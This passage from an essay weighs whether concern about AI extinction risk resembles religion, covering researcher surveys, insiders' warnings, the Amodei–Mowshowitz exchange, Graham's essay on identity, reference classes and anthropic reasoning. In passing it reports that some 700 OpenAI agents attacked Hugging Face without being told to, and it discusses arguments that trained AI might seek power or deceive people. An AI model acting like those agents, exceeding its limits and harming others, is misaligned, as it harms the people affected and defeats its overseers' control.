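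The survey has serious weaknesses. Only about 10 percent of the invited researchers replied, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. The answers also depend on the wording. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but for the automation of every occupation, which sounds almost the same, the date was 2098. If a change of wording can move an answer by 56 years, it would be unwise to rely on the difference between a 5 percent and a 10 percent chance of extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

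In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues object to asking researchers for a probability at all. They think it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. In mid-2024 they asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent of the answers were about existential risk, while nearly 11 percent were about malicious use.

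The two results are compatible. A doctor may see a 10 percent chance of a terrible pandemic and still say that her biggest worry about medicine is staff shortages. Together, the results suggest that many researchers take the risk seriously but few make it their main concern. This counts against calling the concern a religion in every case, at least in Tillich's sense. It also counts against people who share the concern but overstate how much support it has. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. In the AI Impacts survey, 46 percent of respondents thought that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83 percent for the spread of false information.

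Both surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face. A poll by the publication Cybernews is newer, but it reached only 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 percent of them found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

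### Warnings from inside the companies

Some people who build AI have also raised the alarm publicly. In July 2026, employees published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working on model training there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Catholic site Aleteia quotes him as adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said executives sounded calmer in the press than in private.

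Other researchers backed him. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

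Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of DeepMind put them at 10 percent or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high". Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

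Coxon gave up a job over his belief, which is good evidence that he was sincere. But people also give up jobs for their faith, so his sincerity doesn't show whether the belief is a judgement about risk or a religious conviction. His testimony is good evidence of what his colleagues say in private, but much weaker evidence of what AI will do by 2030.

The remedies people ask for reveal more about whether their concern is religious. Aleteia, responding to Coxon, agreed that people should try to prevent disasters, but told its readers that it doesn't really matter when the world will end, because salvation matters most. Coxon complained that two companies were behaving irresponsibly, which the companies could partly address by behaving better.

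### When the label replaces an answer

People who worry about AI existential risk object that calling their belief a religion explains why they hold it without saying what is wrong with it. Watkins (2025) does this in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*. He argues that Yudkowsky's real subject is death, and quotes the bitter eulogy Yudkowsky wrote for his younger brother, who died in 2004, aged 19. Watkins concludes that the warning about AI comes from a very human fear of dying, but says in the same paragraph that he can't tell us whether AI will one day kill us all.

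Watkins may well be right about the motive, but that doesn't settle whether the fear is justified. If a woman became obsessed with wiring after her brother died in a house fire, an electrician would still have to inspect the wiring to find out whether she was right. And if a horror of death can produce both Yudkowsky's early hope for superhuman AI and his later fear of it, it doesn't explain why he moved from one to the other. It explains even less about the hundreds of researchers who put the risk at 10 percent in a survey.

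The label may still help a reader decide how far to trust Yudkowsky's testimony, or help someone decide whether to join a group house full of his admirers, but it doesn't show which of the four premises is false.

### Yudkowsky on cults

Yudkowsky accepted part of the charge long before most of his critics made it. In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007), he argues that any group with an unusual goal, whether good, bad or silly, will drift towards becoming a cult unless its members constantly resist. He compares the effort to air conditioning, because a house warms up again as soon as the power goes off. In his view, even devotion to reason doesn't protect a group. His example is a group that rallied around rationality and objective reality and went "semicultish" anyway, and his footnote points to the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand.

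He also thinks that cultishness comes in degrees, so people should ask how much of it a group has and where. Even science has some, since a journal might favour a paper because its author is famous. Blind review, which hides the author's name from the reviewers, is one way to reduce this bias. In another essay, on Read the Sequences, he mocks people who nervously look up the signs of a cult, notice that their own group doesn't deprive anyone of sleep, and feel reassured.

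If Yudkowsky is right, we should expect some cultish behaviour around any cause, including a correct one, so we learn very little about AI by finding it among people who worry about AI. Those people can therefore take the criticism seriously without giving up their argument.

It could also become a convenient excuse. Describing a danger is much easier than avoiding it, and one reader of the essay asked whether people who study bias become more honest or just better at rationalising. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* reports that several interviewees said Yudkowsky's own essays provide the raw material for a cult, though it adds that he shows little interest in running one.

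### Is the concern a product of the industry?

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), Ball instead attributes the spread of the concern to the AI industry, which he argues has set the terms of the debate. He says the industry has drawn on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thinks the men now believe the myth themselves. In his account, journalists then assumed that Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they build the technology. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (2026), Kohout, who has built and researched AI, also uses the ideologies of the tech world to explain the industry's contradictions.

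Much of this is right. Someone can be excellent at training models and have no special insight into the odds of extinction. A company that warns that its product may overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Mary Phuong of DeepMind, one of the researchers Palisade interviewed, encouraged viewers to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her. Numbers can also spread through repetition. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey question to 241 language models. Their answer matches the median researcher's, but the models learned from what people write, so their answers are not 241 independent opinions.

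However, the industry didn't invent the concern. Yudkowsky's circle influenced some founders of the laboratories, and Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book. The AI Impacts survey also weakens Ball's argument, because company researchers are probably underrepresented in it and the median was still 10 percent. University researchers may not have reached their views independently, since they read the same news as everyone else, but they have less reason to advertise anyone's product.

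Ball says that the real counter-argument concerns the framing rather than the numbers or probabilities. This objection is a good reason to give Hubinger's 10 percent less weight, since most readers have to take that figure on trust. It is a much weaker reply to the premise about goals, which people can check without relying on a forecast. A critic who accepts everything Ball says about myths and money still has to explain why 700 agents attacked a company without being told to.

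## The case that the concern is sound but often held as an identity

Some people accept that AI could kill everyone but think too many of their colleagues hold that belief in the wrong way. Dario Amodei of Anthropic objects to overconfidence and a religious tone. Others worry about how people's thinking changes once a belief becomes part of their identity, and they mostly draw on a short 2009 essay by Paul Graham about arguments on web forums.

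### Amodei's warning

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, mainly to warn people about the dangers of AI. He thought AI systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields might be only a year or two away, and the first danger he listed was that they might have goals of their own. But before describing any of the dangers, he told readers to avoid "doomerism".

He uses the word in two senses. The narrow sense is the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls both false and self-fulfilling. The wider sense is thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". He had already told enthusiasts not to treat AI's benefits as a prophecy of salvation, and he thinks prophecies of doom are unhelpful for much the same reasons.

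He blames "some of the least sensible voices", who he says became the most prominent when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, often through sensationalist social media accounts. He says they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. In his account, a backlash was then inevitable, and the issue became polarised and gridlocked. By 2025 and 2026 politicians were mostly thinking about AI's opportunities, although the danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

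Amodei names nobody, so readers have to work out from his descriptions what would count as quasi-religious. Belief in inevitable doom is one definite candidate, but it is hard to find among the leading pessimists. Yudkowsky and Soares put an "if" in the title of their book, and they campaign for a ban, which would be pointless if nothing could help. Harlan Stewart works for their institute but was speaking for himself in Shapira's interview *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. He put the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 60 to 90 percent, and the chance of disaster at over 90 percent if someone built it with current techniques. Most of his optimism comes from the possibility that nobody will build it. He said he would just relax if he thought doom was inevitable. Amodei could point to Yudkowsky's estimate of 99.5 percent, which is close to inevitable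 for most purposes, but he would then be objecting to how high the estimate is.

Later in the essay, Amodei attributes to many doomers the more specific belief that training will inevitably lead powerful AI systems to seek power or deceive people. He thinks they have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. They may have, but economists who mistake tidy models for proofs aren't usually called religious.

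Language doesn't work as a test either, because Amodei's own essay would fail it. He opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, describes the arrival of powerful AI as a "rite of passage", and says our survival will depend partly on "our spirit and our soul". If he can write this way and still think analytically about risk, other people can too.

That leaves the call for extreme actions, for which the obvious candidate is the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because people could learn little about how AI goes wrong from such weak models. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he now wanted companies to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. So his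 complaint about the people who wanted a pause in 2023 seems to be that they were too early. That is a mistake about evidence and timing, and it tells us little about whether they had made the cause part of their identity.

Amodei doesn't describe anyone who ignored a good counter-argument or treated doubt as disloyalty, which would be signs that people held the belief as a creed. He has worked in AI for twelve years and may well have met people like this, but his readers can't check whether he has.

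### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and is more worried than Amodei, calls Amodei's phrase "quasi-religious" an ad hominem attack in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks it lowers the standing of anyone much more concerned than Amodei and helps Amodei keep his distance from people who say the same about him. In Mowshowitz's view, plain talk about what very capable machines might do is bound to sound like science fiction, because we are building things that used to exist only there. He also thinks Amodei's restraint makes the danger easy to ignore for readers who want to, because the essay talks about "autonomy risks" rather than about everyone dying.

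He also explains the backlash differently. He attributes it mainly to a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake, and partly to the passage of time, because people took their survival so far as a sign that the warnings were overblown. The most quasi-religious remark he had seen recently came from Marc Andreessen, who called AI the Philosopher's Stone.

Neither man offers much evidence for his version of events, and both versions could be true. A lobby could more easily discredit a movement whose loudest members had overreached, and Mowshowitz admits that some did. He says the pause letter was a mistake and that several proposed laws set too low a threshold for the computing power used to train the AI systems they would cover. The two men agree about the clearest case of overreach but disagree about whether religion had anything to do with it.

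They also disagree about whether Amodei describes the pessimists' argument correctly. Amodei says it assumes an AI that pursues only one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's answer that the number of goals is irrelevant. Yudkowsky uses the example of a machine that wants only paperclips because it is easier to explain, and he expects the same result from one that wants paperclips and staples. He is right about the number of goals, because power would be useful to either machine. But his answer doesn't settle whether a system trained on human writing would pursue its goals as ruthlessly as those machines. Researchers can study that question without deciding who is religious.

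Stewart adds that people can't defend themselves against a charge that names no one, and that Amodei contributes to the backlash he warns about when he uses such labels. One researcher who puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 40 percent made the related objection that Amodei's wording makes it easy to confuse thinking the risk is very high with being sensationalist. Some people who hold that view are sensationalists, but that doesn't make the view sensationalist.

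The interviewer, Liron Shapira, took the charge more personally, saying he was "always deeply offended" when people called doomers religious. He placed himself and Stewart in "the MIRI cluster", named after Yudkowsky's institute, and described its people as the calmest and most rational anyone could find. That sounds a lot like a social identity whose members think they are better than other people. But people also take offence at false accusations, so the offence he took is only slight evidence that this one is true.

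### Graham's argument

Unlike Amodei, Graham gives a reason why someone might reason badly about a correct belief. He begins *Keep Your Identity Small* (2009) by observing that discussions of religion and politics go wrong on web forums in a way that discussions of baking don't. He rejects the explanation that these subjects have no right answers, because some political questions, such as what a policy will cost, do have definite answers, and people argue about those just as badly.

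He thinks the real cause is that religion and politics become part of people's identity. He argues that people can't argue fruitfully about something that is part of their identity, because they are partisans, and that this also spoils their private thinking. He concludes that, all else being equal, people should let as few things into their identity as possible. He says that the more labels you have, "the dumber they make you", and recommends not considering yourself an X at all, rather than calling yourself an X who tolerates Y.

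Whether a topic leads to quarrels depends on who is discussing it. Citizens of a country that fought in a recent battle will probably quarrel about it, but nobody would know which side to take over a Bronze Age battle. Programmers fight about programming languages because many of them identify with one. Graham cautions that such questions can still have answers, since some languages are better designed than others. Likewise, AI risk could be real even if people make their views on it part of their identity and quarrel about it endlessly.

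The first premise is weaker than it looks. Graham says that people are partisan about their identities "by definition". If by "identity" he means whatever someone is partisan about, the premise is true but implies nothing about labels. A woman might call herself a vegetarian and still discuss the evidence on diet calmly. If he means the labels people give themselves, the premise is a claim about psychology, and his only evidence for it is what he has seen on forums. The step from public argument to private thought is also uncertain, because a person may refuse to concede anything in front of an audience and then change her mind afterward. Psychologists have run experiments on how identity affects reasoning, so the argument doesn't have to rest on Graham's impressions.

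Graham allows one kind of exception. He says calling yourself a scientist may be harmless because it commits you only to following the evidence, and he compares it to a sign in a cupboard that says the cupboard must be kept empty. That is true of an ideal scientist, but a real one may have spent thirty years on a theory that carries her name, which makes the theory part of her identity.

### "Doomer" and "longtermist"

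People who worry about AI have applied Graham's essay to their own labels. One of them argued against the word "doomer". If you say that someone believes AI will probably kill us, given the evidence she has seen, you describe a judgement she might revise tomorrow, but if you call her a doomer, you seem to describe what she is. Other people then become "not-doomers", and since friends tend to have similar beliefs, the two sides soon look like tribes.

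The word is also vague. The same writer first took it to mean someone who puts the probability of doom above about 80 percent, then asked a few people at a party and found they used it differently. The suggested replacements are a plain description, such as "people who assign 80 percent or more to doom", or "AI pessimist" when a shorter term is needed. Because a long phrase makes it tedious to talk about people, it may encourage everyone to discuss arguments instead.

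How the labels handle a change of mind seems a good measure of this. Suppose a researcher lowers her estimate of the risk from 75 percent to 30 percent after reading a good paper. She has updated a forecast, but if she is known as a doomer, she also appears to have left a camp, and people in both camps will comment on it. Amodei's term "doomerism" makes this worse because "-ism" suggests a doctrine. His critics have used the word against Anthropic as well, so in practice it often means little more than being more worried than the speaker.

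However, Graham's argument is about labels that people give themselves, and outsiders use "doomer" more than the people it describes do. Someone who hears the word as an insult hasn't made it part of their identity, so the danger is greater for those who adopt it. Stewart tries not to spread the word but thinks fighting it is hopeless, and he sympathises with journalists who need a short name for an unfamiliar group. Shapira, whose show is called *Doom Debates*, thinks the label is workable because most ordinary people he talks to nod along when he suggests that AI might kill everyone. He may be right about its effect on the public, but the name of his show would make it awkward for him to change his mind.

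The same problem comes up in the debate over "longtermist," a label people chose for themselves. Longtermism is the belief that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks today. It usually relies on two moral beliefs, that future people matter and that they don't matter less merely because they live later. It also relies on two factual beliefs, that the future could be very big and that we can predictably improve it.

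An effective altruist who accepts much of this argued that people should still not call themselves longtermists, because new evidence could refute the factual beliefs behind longtermism. She gave the example of an American in 2012 who worked out that her donations would do the most good in poor countries. That donor would hardly have called herself a "poor-country-ist", and she could have switched without a crisis if a better way to help turned up in America. People who adopt the label may also pick up the beliefs of others who use it. Someone who cares about the far future and thinks engineered pandemics are the biggest threat to it might drift towards worrying about AI because other longtermists do.

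One reader replied that he would go on calling himself a longtermist, because he was confident in all four beliefs and saw little value in reconsidering them every week. He added that the argument would rule out almost any identity that involves a belief. Another reader gave the example of atheism, which the right evidence could refute, though few people think atheists should avoid the word. The original writer conceded that the argument was too broad as it stood.

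Several people in the exchange preferred identities built around a question to ones built around an answer. On this view, "effective altruist" is safer than "longtermist" because it commits a person only to asking how to do the most good. Others doubted this was true in practice, saying that the movement had settled on a few answers, including work on AI, and that someone who strongly disagreed with all of them would probably not feel part of it. Like Graham's empty cupboard, a label that starts as a question can fill up with answers as the people who share it come to agree.

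The objection applies more strongly to concern about AI than to longtermism, because more of the concern about AI depends on facts that could change within a few years. Someone whose identity depends on AI being deadly by 2030 will find out fairly soon whether that is true, while a self-described longtermist can wait a long time for a refutation.

### A worldview that reinforces itself

Another critic in effective altruism thinks the problem goes beyond labels and describes much of the movement's AI safety work as a single worldview, in which machines as capable as people are coming soon and almost everything else matters because of them. People who share this worldview argue about whether AI will take over suddenly or gradually, a question that people outside it may reject.

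The proposed mechanism is selection followed by feedback. People who feel the danger most urgently are the most likely to join the field. As they become senior, they set the research agenda and award grants to work that fits their view of the danger. Newcomers learn that view as they learn the job, and the cycle repeats.

The author admits that this account is a rough draft based on impressions. A commenter who had attended a broader AI safety conference said it didn't match the people there, who seemed cautious and also worried about war, inequality and climate change. The author replied that the account was meant to describe only effective altruists who work on AI safety.

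Selection of this kind happens in most fields. People who think earthquakes are a serious danger are more likely to become seismologists, but that doesn't make earthquakes less dangerous. So the loop doesn't show that the worldview is false. It does make agreement within the field weaker evidence than it looks, because many of those who disagreed never joined or have left. The critic goes too far in suggesting that the evidence persuades only people who already share the worldview, since people who don't share it can also see that the attack on Hugging Face was alarming.

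The post's most useful claim is that insiders sometimes assume an outsider who disagrees hasn't engaged with the arguments, reasons badly, is evil, or is too frightened to face the truth. A group that explains every disagreement by a defect in the person who disagrees can't learn from any of them. Amodei's essay needed examples of this kind of conduct but didn't give any. Critics who attribute fear of AI to a religious temperament are doing the same thing.

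### The dissent from Graham

Some readers thought Graham's essay overlooked what identity is good for. Ben Landau-Taylor, in *Use Your Identity Carefully*, considers the essay about 90 percent correct. He agrees that identity shouldn't constrain what you believe, since you want to follow the evidence. But most people want to constrain their actions, because they often fail to act on their own best judgement, and he thinks identity is one of the most effective tools for that.

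He had once thought of himself as someone who didn't wear jeans. He knew jeans were fine at casual events but couldn't bring himself to wear them until he noticed the problem and chose to drop that part of his self-image. He then spent several months deliberately cultivating an identity as a person who makes events happen, and found himself organising a tree-climbing expedition and a large gathering in Boston. He compares identity to a bandsaw, which is dangerous but sometimes the best tool for the job, and warns that most identities are a hindrance.

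His success depends partly on the identity he picked. No discovery could refute "a person who makes events happen", because it doesn't rest on any disputed claim about the world. Someone who saw herself as "a person who is saving humanity from AI" would be just as motivated, but her identity would include a claim about AI, and she would have to give up part of herself to abandon it. If she saw herself as someone who acts on serious dangers, she could learn that AI isn't one of them and keep her identity.

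Others advise people to have more identities instead of fewer. Helvellyn, an Effective Altruism Forum user, keeps many strands to their identity so that a challenge to any one feels less threatening. A related account treats an identity as a strategy for meeting one's needs. A rejected manuscript is devastating for a writer who has no other source of money or friends, but only disappointing for one who is also a successful musician. By this account, Graham's advice is hard to follow because it addresses the label but not the need. A young man whose only friends are graffiti artists will defend graffiti fiercely whatever he calls himself, because without it he would have no friends.

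If that is correct, an activist whose friends and salary all depend on the danger from AI won't think more clearly just because he stops calling himself an activist. He would do better to make some friends who never talk about AI. The critic of the single worldview also recommends a richer life outside the movement.

Trying directly to have a small identity can also backfire. One writer compares it to suppressing an emotion, because the wish to belong remains and the person just stops noticing it. Another read Graham's essay at school and resolved never to identify as anything. He used no labels, but he still depended on being funny and unflappable, and felt attacked when anyone threatened that. A person can also become proud of having no labels, which turns "someone with a small identity" into another label.

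One reader accepts this and prefers an identity based on how he handles evidence. He says that seeing himself as intellectually honest, no matter what, helped him leave his religion. The rationalist community has roughly this kind of identity, which may help members give up mistaken beliefs but also make it harder for them to admit that they have been reasoning badly. In the interview about Amodei, Shapira accused Amodei of "a really low blow" and shortly afterward said that he and Stewart were both skilled at separating how well someone argues from whether they agree with that person.

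## Whether likeness to religion counts against the claim

Predictions that the world is about to end have a terrible record. The warning about AI is another such prediction, so perhaps it deserves little weight. This argument doesn't depend on finding a false premise in the case for AI risk. Most people delete an email about an unexpected inheritance without checking whether a distant uncle has died, because they know such emails are usually scams.

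### The record of failed apocalypses

Briggs (2022) made the argument to effective altruists on their own forum, in *The AI messiah*. He imagines a man who tells you that God is coming to earth, maybe in 20 years and maybe in 200. The man says that we will all die or suffer something worse if we aren't ready, but that if we are, we will have heaven on earth and our descendants might spread across the galaxy. Briggs thinks most arguments for investing heavily in AI alignment (giving AI systems the goals people want) have the same form. Because people have made many such claims and all of them have been wrong so far, he gives these arguments a weight very close to zero.

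He would also give little weight to surveys of experts in the community that makes the claim. Earlier prophecies had learned believers too, and anyone who deferred to them would have been wrong. If he is right, surveys in which AI researchers put the risk at 10 percent don't rebut his argument.

Ben Landau-Taylor, who also defended identity as a tool for action, extends the record to secular predictions in his history of technological apocalypses in Palladium. He dates the first popular one to just after the First World War, when writers and statesmen expected ever more powerful weapons to destroy civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years'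 War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, nuclear winter (soot from burning cities blocking the sun), famine, exhausted mines, pollution and global warming.

In each case, Landau-Taylor says, intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound given their assumptions. Some of them then argue, on much weaker grounds, that it could happen within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the caveats. The public loses interest after twenty or thirty years, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. He thinks people who fear AI are making the same leap from "possible in principle" to "soon".

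But he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He says each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately from the broader trend. He also accepts that technology becomes more destructive over time, so we are presumably closer to a real apocalypse than people were in 1918. He advises readers to "hold out for a full argument" with no steps missing. This is much weaker than Briggs's conclusion, because Briggs gives readers a reason not to bother checking the argument.

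Landau-Taylor's list includes both predictions that failed and predictions that haven't. Baldwin was wrong, because the war came and civilisation survived. The zoologist Paul Ehrlich was wrong too, since his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* led people to expect mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s. But nuclear winter is a prediction about what would follow a large nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. Landau-Taylor says smoke from oil fires and wildfires didn't behave as the models predicted, which would be a reason to doubt the models but doesn't mean the prediction has failed. He also says rich countries largely solved the problem of pollution by requiring cleaner technology, and a warning isn't wrong if people avoid the harm by acting on it.

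### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the odds of a new one. Briggs's reference class is claims that a godlike being is coming who will reward us if we prepare and destroy us if we don't. One of his readers preferred a class of warnings about sudden, drastic change. The reader imagined a physicist warning in 1942 that atomic weapons were coming, and a doctor warning in January 2020 that a new disease might kill millions. In the reader's last example, an Aztec scout in 1519 reports strangers in giant boats, and a few priests think a god may have returned. A sceptic ignores the report because the priests have so often been wrong, and the Spanish soon destroy his civilisation.

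The Aztec example is good because it shows that a warning can be true even when it is part of a false religious story. But the reader chose all three examples because they came true, so they are no fairer a sample than a list of failed prophets.

Popular versions of the argument often rely on even fewer cases. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 says that Yann LeCun compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, replies that one false alarm shows only that false alarms exist, which everyone already knew. People also worried too little about tobacco and lead in petrol. He says anyone using false alarms as a guide would have to show that they are more common than real dangers people ignored. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake. It cites Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day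 before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one, but that story doesn't show that superintelligence is possible.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to do this more systematically by collecting reference classes and working out the chance of extinction that each suggests. The table gives his 50-year figures for three of the classes.

| Reference class | Examples | Weighted average | Range |
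|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Large animals after humans arrived, island birds after new mammals arrived | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Threatening inventions | Past inventions that could have seemed dangerous | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovae, biological weapons | 0.005% | 0 to 0.056% |

The first average is more than a thousand times the last. Depending on how he combines the classes, his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He concludes that the record gives some reason for concern, though most of the classes don't support a chance of doom above one half.

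Small changes in how the class is defined also make a big difference. About half of all large animal species died out shortly after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the others. He divides the rate by the number of species in the class, which gives about 6 percent for great apes and about 0.1 percent for all 450 or so primate species.

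The figure for inventions has a similar weakness. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero, and he has to combine it with an assumption about what the rate might be. He chose a standard distribution, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives an estimate of 0.5/(*n* + 1) after *n* inventions without an extinction. Ten inventions would give about 4.5 percent and a hundred about 0.5 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which inventions are counted as having looked threatening.

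Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. For example, someone who uses the fate of other animals as the reference class should worry more.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction from AI has no usable reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to estimate its probability. A reference class is useful to the extent that the process behind the past events resembles the process behind the new one. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics.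 But Narayanan and Kapoor say we can learn nothing from the extinction of other animals about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor use this argument against people who want policies based on a 10 percent risk, but it works equally well against Briggs, because if no class of past events can support an estimate of 10 percent, none can support an estimate of nearly zero. They could reply that governments need good evidence before restricting people's freedom, so those who want restrictions should have to supply it. That is a reasonable rule for governments, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

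By their standard, religious prophecy is an especially poor reference class for predicting what AI will do. Preachers get their dates from scripture, while companies build and sell AI systems. Another of Briggs's readers asked what he would think if the man who says God is coming could show that anyone can pray to this god and get results, that companies already make billions from prayer, and that the prayers work better every year. That evidence would be a reason to take the god seriously, but it wouldn't show that he planned to kill us.

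Briggs groups cases by the kind of story people tell. He could reasonably reply that people keep telling this story and being wrong, which is a reason to distrust those telling it now. These cases are better evidence about how far to trust a warning than about what a machine would do.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religion, argues that to earn that trust, a group must clearly distinguish its prediction from the failed ones and show why the difference makes it credible. The author thinks climate scientists meet this standard. One assessment covered 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All of them correctly projected warming, and 10 got the rate about right. The author thinks AI researchers fall short because they have overpromised since the 1950s. Japan's government, for example, put $850 million into a "Fifth Generation" computer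 project that ended in disappointment in 1992.

This is a better test than looking for prophets and sacred texts, because it relies on predictions that people can check. But the failed predictions were about how soon AI would become capable. They are a reason to doubt anyone who names a year, but little evidence about whether a very capable system would be dangerous. Some predictions have also been too slow. In a debate reported in The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), Steven Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, said the speed of recent progress had surprised even the companies.

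### Nobody survives to record an extinction

Humanity's survival of every predicted apocalypse is weak evidence that it will survive this one. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark point out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that any observer will find that their own species has survived so far, which is called an observation selection effect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this effect leads people to underestimate, from the historical record, how often catastrophes that kill all observers occur.

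*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a simple model. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe happened at some point in our past, and *Q* the chance that humans would exist today if it did. Given that we do exist, the probability that it happened is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the catastrophe had a 50 percent chance of happening and that humans had a 10 percent chance of surviving it. The formula gives 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. People who exist will therefore usually find no such catastrophe in their past and may conclude that such catastrophes are rare, even though the chance was one half. If nobody could have survived, *Q* is zero and the past will look completely safe however large *P* was.

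Survival may still count as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, if humanity has survived many supposed threats, perhaps most of them weren't very dangerous. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning goes, but survival is at best weak evidence of this.

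With AI, there is a simpler reason not to take comfort from the past. Humanity has never faced a superintelligence, so its survival so far does not show that it would survive one.

The selection effect explains fewer of the failed predictions than believers in AI risk might like. If the famines Ehrlich predicted had happened, billions of people would have survived to see that he was right. Most religious prophecies would also have left plenty of witnesses. Landau-Taylor notes that Christian millenarians, for example, expected Christ to transform society into a permanent utopia. These failures are fair evidence that people who predict dramatic change tend to exaggerate. But anyone who cites Ehrlich's failure also has to count the disasters short of extinction that did happen, and Alexander lists the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. Humanity has a much worse record of avoiding mass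 death than of avoiding extinction.

### When the origin of a belief matters

Geraci may be right that hopes for AI descend from Jewish and Christian hopes for the end of the world. Concluding from this that the beliefs are false would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. But origins sometimes matter. Suppose you think it is 30 degrees outside because your thermometer reads 30, and then you learn that it has been stuck there since last summer. It may still be 30 degrees, but you have lost your reason for believing it, since the thermometer would have read 30 whatever the weather.

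In philosophy, a debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by explaining what caused it. It works when the cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, and the believer has no other good reason to hold it. A critic who wanted to debunk concern about AI risk would therefore have to show both that people would fear AI even if it were harmless, and that they have no good reason for their fear.

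A reader of Briggs's essay gave an example that shows why the second part is difficult. Suppose you go outside on a sunny day and the most optimistic man in the world tells you the weather is lovely. You can see the sky, so it would be silly to doubt it just because he always says so. His optimism would matter only if you were indoors and had to take his word for it.

Many people can't judge the technical arguments about AI, so they rely on the fact that experts are worried. Debunking arguments do weaken that evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same selection and reinforcement among AI researchers that a critic described in effective altruism's AI safety work. They also think a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. If so, an expert's estimate is partly a sign of loyalty. But someone who has examined the arguments for herself doesn't depend on the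 experts' testimony.

The student's essay goes further and says that religious tradition explains why AI researchers keep promising too much. One of its examples, the Japanese Fifth Generation project, counts against this, because Geraci uses Japan as his example of a country where a different religious background produced a different story about robots. A wish for funding would explain inflated promises in countries with either background.

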